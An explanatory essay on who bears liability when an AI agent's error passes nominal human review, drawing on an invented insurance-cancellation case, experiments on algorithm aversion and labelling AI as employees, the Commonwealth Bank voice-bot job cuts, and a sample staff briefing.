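In an invented case in California, a home insurance company buys an AI agent that looks for unpaid premiums and prepares cancellations. One customer pays on time from a new bank account, but without her policy number on the payment. The agent finds no payment under her number and writes: "Premium unpaid, two reminders sent, cancel." A reviewer who handles 240 such lines in an eight-hour shift, or one every two minutes, approves it, and the agent cancels the policy. Both reminders had gone to an email address that the customer had asked the company to replace. Three weeks later a fire does $80,000 of damage, and the company refuses to pay.

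The customer's simplest claim against the company is breach of contract. She paid, so the company had no right to cancel, and it owes her the $80,000. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or explain how the agent works. AB 316 prevents the company from arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but that argument would have failed anyway, because the company cancelled the policy, whatever tool it used. The company can't pass the liability to the reviewer either, since an employer is generally liable for what its employees do at work.

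She may also claim that the company broke its duty to treat her in good faith, which in California can lead to damages beyond the value of the policy. The division of work matters to this claim because her lawyer will ask what the company did to find out whether she had paid, and its only check was a reviewer reading six words. The reviewer had two minutes, which might have been enough to find the payment, but nothing on the screen gave them a reason to look for it.

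The customer's claim against the vendor is much weaker. She has no contract with the vendor, and courts are often reluctant to let strangers sue in negligence for purely financial loss. Her loss is purely financial because the agent caused her to lose the insurance money but didn't cause the fire. For the same reason, product liability would probably not help her, even if a court accepted that the agent was a product. She might rely on the reasoning in the Workday case, since the vendor's software carried out one of an insurer's traditional functions, but that case depends on employment statutes.

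In a claim against the vendor, the company can argue that the agent should have reported an unmatched payment of exactly the right amount. Suppose a jury would hold the vendor 60% responsible for the $80,000, or $48,000, but the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees of $30,000. The company then bears at least $50,000, and more if its own insurance policy excludes AI.

#### If full evidence was attached

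If the reviewer's screen had also shown the company's list of unmatched payments, with the customer's name and the exact amount near the top, the company would still owe $80,000 on the contract claim. But its claim against the vendor would be weaker, because the vendor would have supplied the information needed to stop the mistake and the company's employee would have approved the cancellation anyway. A jury might then hold the vendor only 20% responsible, or $16,000, and the cap would no longer matter.

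The claim of bad faith could go either way. A company that gave its staff the right documents has a better process than one that gave them a single line. But a record showing that the reviewer had the proof of payment open for four seconds before clicking "approve" would be very damaging. Inside the company, as at the benefits office, blame depends on whether the reviewer had time to read the attached documents.

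Attached evidence therefore protects a deployer only if the deployer's staff can use it. Otherwise it mainly protects the vendor, which has good reason to supply as many documents as possible, whether or not they are easy to read.

#### If the vendor sold the product as autonomous

In the one-line summary example, the company would still owe the customer $80,000 if the vendor's brochure had promised an "autonomous" agent that "checks every payment record" and needs no human approval. The company couldn't defend itself by saying that it bought an autonomous product, because AB 316 bars that argument for anyone who used the AI as well as for the vendor that made it.

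The brochure does help the company against the vendor. The promise to check every payment record was false, so the company may claim misrepresentation or breach of warranty, and courts don't always enforce a liability cap against a party that lied. The vendor would also find it harder to blame the reviewer after telling the company it didn't need one. The vendor could reply that the company kept a reviewer, so it can't have believed the brochure. The company's best answer would be that it gave the reviewer only one line to read because it believed the brochure.

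The contract may contradict the brochure. If it requires the company to review every cancellation and says that no earlier promises count, the company may be unable to rely on the brochure's claim that the agent is "autonomous". To avoid this, the company can ask the vendor before signing to put the brochure's claims into the contract, along with a figure for how often the agent misses a payment. If the vendor refuses, the company has a reason to show its reviewers more than one line about each cancellation.

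## What staff are told about an AI system before they use it

In the cancelled policy example, the company may have given its reviewer only one line to read because it believed false claims in a brochure. Employers pass claims like these on to their staff through training, product names, targets and announcements. Researchers have varied such messages in experiments and measured how people then treated the system.

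The experiments measure three outcomes, and a message can improve one while making another worse. Some measure whether people like the system and would keep it, and others measure how often people use it or follow its advice. Only a few measure correct use, meaning that people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. It warns that researchers who only count how often people agree with an AI will mistake compliance for good judgment. Employers can make the same mistake with staff surveys, which measure liking, and usage dashboards, which measure use, because neither shows whether reviewers catch errors.

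### Earlier experiments on imperfect software

Two lines of research from before AI agents still shape the subject. In the first, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an email assistant that highlighted sentences asking for a meeting. They set its accuracy at 50% so that it would fall short of the roughly 75% that people in their pretests expected. They then tried three ways of preparing users: a dial stating that the assistant was 50% accurate, examples showing how it judged sentences, and a slider for choosing more or fewer highlights.

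In a study of 116 people, a dial giving an AI assistant's accuracy as 50% lowered people's expectations. Those who saw it still expected the assistant to be right about 68% of the time, compared with 79% for those who did not see it.

In a second study, 325 people handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Each version was right about 10 emails and wrong about the other 10, but the two made different kinds of mistake.

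| | More false alarms | More missed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Emails wrongly highlighted | 8 | 2 |
| Meeting requests missed | 2 | 8 |
| Accuracy as users judged it afterwards | about 71% | about 58% |
| Average acceptance, from 1 to 7 | 5.65 | 5.12 |

The researchers had expected people to prefer fewer false alarms. They suggest that users minded missed requests more because ignoring a wrong highlight takes less effort than scheduling a meeting by hand.

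In a study of an email assistant that detected requests, preparing users raised average acceptance only for the version that missed more requests, from 4.56 to 5.23. Giving users a slider had the clearest effect, although the slider apparently did not change how the assistant behaved, since the researchers had fixed each version's mistakes in advance. Telling users the assistant's accuracy had a weaker effect, which fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Prepared users liked the assistant more, but they did not handle their emails more accurately or faster.

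The second line of research examines how people respond after seeing software make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to play a university admissions officer and predict how well business students had done. Participants could base their bonus on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model. Some of them first saw the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results.

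In all four studies that varied whether people saw the model's forecasts, those who had seen them were less likely to choose the model. The choice cost them money. In the first study, the model would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for people's own forecasts. When the task was predicting how many airline passengers left each American state, the model's errors were about half as large as people's, yet participants who had seen it perform were still less likely to choose it. Seeing the model make small mistakes reduced confidence in it every time, while seeing people make larger mistakes had no consistent effect on confidence in people.

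Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported that people prefer advice from algorithms to advice from other people, the opposite of the preference Dietvorst and colleagues reported. The two findings can be reconciled, because most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who knew nothing about the model's performance were willing to use it. Staff may therefore start out trusting a new system and abandon it after the first visible mistake, even if they make more mistakes than it does.

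#### A little control

In experiments reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told all participants in advance that a model predicting students' test scores was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts completely.

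A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts, because more of them used the model, which forecast better than they did. Reviewers of an agent's work, however, have to find the cases in which the agent is wrong. A message that makes them follow the agent more often may lead them to miss more of its errors.

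Letting people adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles persuaded nearly as many of them to use it as letting them adjust it by 10, although a change of 2 can't repair a forecast that is wrong by 17. An employer could therefore win staff over by letting them make corrections too small to matter, which would be another form of nominal review. The university's security analysts had much more control, since they could rewrite the agent's instructions and delete its verdicts. But some of their preference for drafts made with their own prompts may still have come from the feeling of control.

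These experiments can't show what the stated error did to people's choices, because every participant received it.

### Calling the software an employee

In 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human workers. It withdrew part of the plan after criticism, according to Fortune (2026), but the idea has spread. The magazine Success reports a survey of 1,261 human resources and finance managers in which 31% said they described AI as a teammate or employee. AI agents appeared on the organisation chart at 23% of their companies.

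Emma Wiles and colleagues, working with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), then tested the label on the same managers. Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents with planted errors. Every group reviewed the same documents, but the researchers told one group that an AI tool had written them, another that a human employee named Alex had, and a third that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had, according to The State of Brand, a trade site.

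According to BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was described as an "employee". The share of accountability they took for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and the share they gave the AI rose by 8. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*, managers who thought they were reviewing an AI employee's work were 44% more likely to pass it on for further review instead of checking it themselves.

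In Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says the managers were "kicking it down the road" because they no longer felt the checking was their job. She doesn't think they trusted the AI more. In a comparison quoted by PYMNTS, she says somebody who calls a spreadsheet Steve may eventually believe "that Steve made a mistake".

Sending more documents to a second reader may only partly make up for a less careful first reading. Suppose that reviewers each catch 60% of the errors in a tool's documents and send a quarter of the documents to an equally good colleague. Together they would catch 66%. With the "employee" label, each reviewer would catch 49% and send on 36% of the documents, and together they would catch about 58%. The extra referrals would recover only about 3 of the 11 percentage points that the first reviewer lost, and would take more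 of the colleagues' time.

The effect may apply to fewer people than the full sample of 1,261 suggests. The State of Brand attributes the results to managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, a detail missing from BCG's summary. That would be 23% of the sample, or about 290 people, with fewer than 100 for each label if the researchers divided them evenly. Those companies may differ from others in other ways, so the experiment can't show that putting AI on the chart made their managers susceptible to the effect. The experiment also didn't test the word "agent", which most vendors use.

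Even so, calling software an employee has no obvious benefit to weigh against the risk. It also misleads managers about the law, because they or their company would in practice bear the responsibility they gave to ALEX-3.

### What staff think their managers want to see

Employers also send a message by choosing what to monitor. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with AI recommendations. Their chance of a contract extension depended on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they had relied on the AI, the workers followed its recommendations less often and performed worse.

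The workers had no obvious reason to hide their reliance on the AI, since they knew the evaluator had instructions to judge how accurate they would be at this same task with the AI's help. The effect persisted even when Almog reassured the evaluator that the workers had a strong record. Workers feared that relying heavily on the AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment, and they thought working with AI required that confidence.

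This result helps explain why the university's security analysts used their agent so freely once it attached screenshots, since managers could not read the logs showing which drafts they had kept. It is also a reason to be careful with override rates, because some staff may reject good outputs to look independent if they know a manager sees how often each of them overrules the AI.

A target for AI use gives staff the opposite message. At the software company that wanted to double its output, the chief technology officer told developers by email that heavy use was welcome, and silent approvals roughly doubled. Every developer received the email at the same time, so the company can't tell from its records how much of the increase the email caused. An employer could test the effect of a target by giving it to only some teams and counting the planted errors that each group caught. This would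 add little cost if the employer were already introducing the target in stages.

### Error rates and prompts to check

Recent experiments that told participants an AI's error rate, such as Microsoft's phishing trial and the trial of physicians using ChatGPT-5.1, also gave them other information, so they don't show the effect of the error rate alone. The phishing analysts readily accepted the AI's wrong clearances, which suggests that even an accurate error rate may lead people to miss the AI's errors.

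*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used AI-assisted writing tasks to test prompts meant to make people think while they check. One group received prompts about the assumptions in the AI's plan for the work, a second received "what if" questions, a third received both, and a fourth received neither. Three of the five tasks contained deliberate errors.

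The group with the prompt about assumptions was the least likely both to miss errors and to correct work that was already sound. The group with the "what if" questions missed errors most often, more than the group with no prompt. The differences in missed errors were statistically significant but modest. The experiment measured correct use, and its results suggest that telling reviewers where to look works better than a general instruction to think critically. This may be because reviewers can check a plan's assumptions on the page, while a hypothetical question may draw attention away from what the AI wrote. That is only a guess, and results from a writing task may not apply well to reviewing insurance claims.

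### A voice bot at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its staff's union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bot triaged incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

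In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, members at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) said that call volumes were rising, not falling, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. It argued that the bank had not been open about call volumes, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

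On 21 August the bank reversed the decision. It told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant after all. It apologised to the 45 employees, who could stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payment.

CBA admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed. It didn't say in that statement that the bot had failed or that calls had risen. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) reported that a bank spokesman had said its technology was making it "easier and faster for customers to get help".

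Both sides' accounts may have been accurate. A bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the number reaching staff still rises, if customers are calling more often for other reasons. The remaining calls may also take longer, because a bot deals most easily with short, simple questions. Staff would notice this at once, but it would not show up in a count of the calls the bot handled.

A reduction of 2,000 calls a week would not obviously justify cutting 45 jobs either. If the 45 employees worked a 38-hour week, they supplied 1,710 hours, or 51 minutes for each call the bot saved. Even if they spent only half their time on the phone, each saved call would have had to last about 26 minutes. If calls averaged 10 minutes, the bot saved about 333 hours a week, the full-time work of roughly 9 people, or 18 if half their time went on other duties. The bank may have counted other savings, but the published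 figure does not support the size of the cut.

According to Information Age, the Swedish payments company Klarna replaced customer service staff with AI chatbots and then rehired some of them. Commonwealth Bank learned about its staffing needs earlier and changed course while the 45 affected employees could still choose to stay. A company that has already let people go may have to recruit and train again, and may not get the same people back.

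The announcement may also have affected how staff treated the bot, although nobody measured this. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants were more willing to bet on the model when it competed with a stranger than when it competed with them. The researchers suggest that people may be more averse to an algorithm that threatens to replace them. An employer that presents a system as a replacement may therefore struggle to tell which complaints come from real faults and which from fear. At Commonwealth Bank, the staff with the most to lose could also see the queue best, and the bank would have planned better if it had checked their reports before announcing the cuts.

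### What a briefing should contain

A briefing for operators, the staff who work with the system day to day, should begin by explaining which cases the system handles, which it passes on, and what work people still do behind the scenes. Presto warned that its drive-through software would perform worse at first, which at least allowed restaurants to prepare. The briefing should call the system software or a tool, since managers in the BCG experiment found more errors when the AI was labelled that way. It should not give the system a person's name.

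**Known failure types** matter as much as overall accuracy. The two email assistants were equally accurate, but users of one needed to ignore false highlights, while users of the other needed to search for missed requests. A reviewer who knows only that a system is 90% accurate doesn't know which to do. The best examples come from the organisation's own cases, such as the security agent's tendency to treat harmless tunnels as suspicious on a campus full of student projects.

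**Measured error rates** should cover the cases the system closes as well as those it flags, and include how often staff make the same mistakes unaided. Without that comparison, people may judge the software against perfection. The comparison may not be enough, because many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rejected the model after seeing it outperform them. People told that the email assistant was 50% accurate also still expected higher accuracy. Staff should therefore see updated results regularly, and the employer should measure them again whenever the vendor changes the software.

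The briefing also has to state what the reviewer is responsible for, because managers took less responsibility when they thought an AI employee had done the work. It should name the person responsible for cases that no reviewer sees, and promise that nobody will lose credit for following or overruling the AI if the final decision is sound. That promise alone probably won't work, because workers in Almog's study hid their reliance on AI even though they knew the evaluator was judging accuracy. Managers would do better to leave individual reliance on the AI out of performance reviews.

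Finally, staff need to know how to dispute an output. The number of disputes that change a decision or lead to a software correction is a better test of whether they have real power than their satisfaction, because the forecasting experiments suggest that people welcome almost any power to make changes. Staff should also be able to challenge claims about the system as a whole. At Commonwealth Bank, the dispute over call volumes went to a tribunal before the bank reversed its decision.

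For the benefits office in the earlier example, which gives reviewers 3 minutes for each flagged application, a briefing could fit on one page. Some details here are invented, but the counts come from that example:

> This software reads every application and closes the ones it rates as sound. You decide the rest. In our last test of 1,000 applications, it closed 850 and sent 150 to reviewers. Eighteen of the 150 contained a serious error, so most of the files you see will be fine. Two of the closed files also contained a serious error. Reviewers using the software found 16 of the 20 errors. Staff reading every file without it would find about 18, but would need 83 hours instead of 7.5. The software often misses handwritten changes and income from a second job, so check for both in the attached documents. You are responsible for whether those documents support your decision, and the triage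 manager is responsible for the files the software closes. If 3 minutes is not enough for a file, mark it "needs time". This will not count against you. If you think the software is wrong, overrule it and write one line explaining why. The triage manager reads every note and replies within two working days. If three people report the same fault, we will stop closing that type of application automatically until we have checked the fault.
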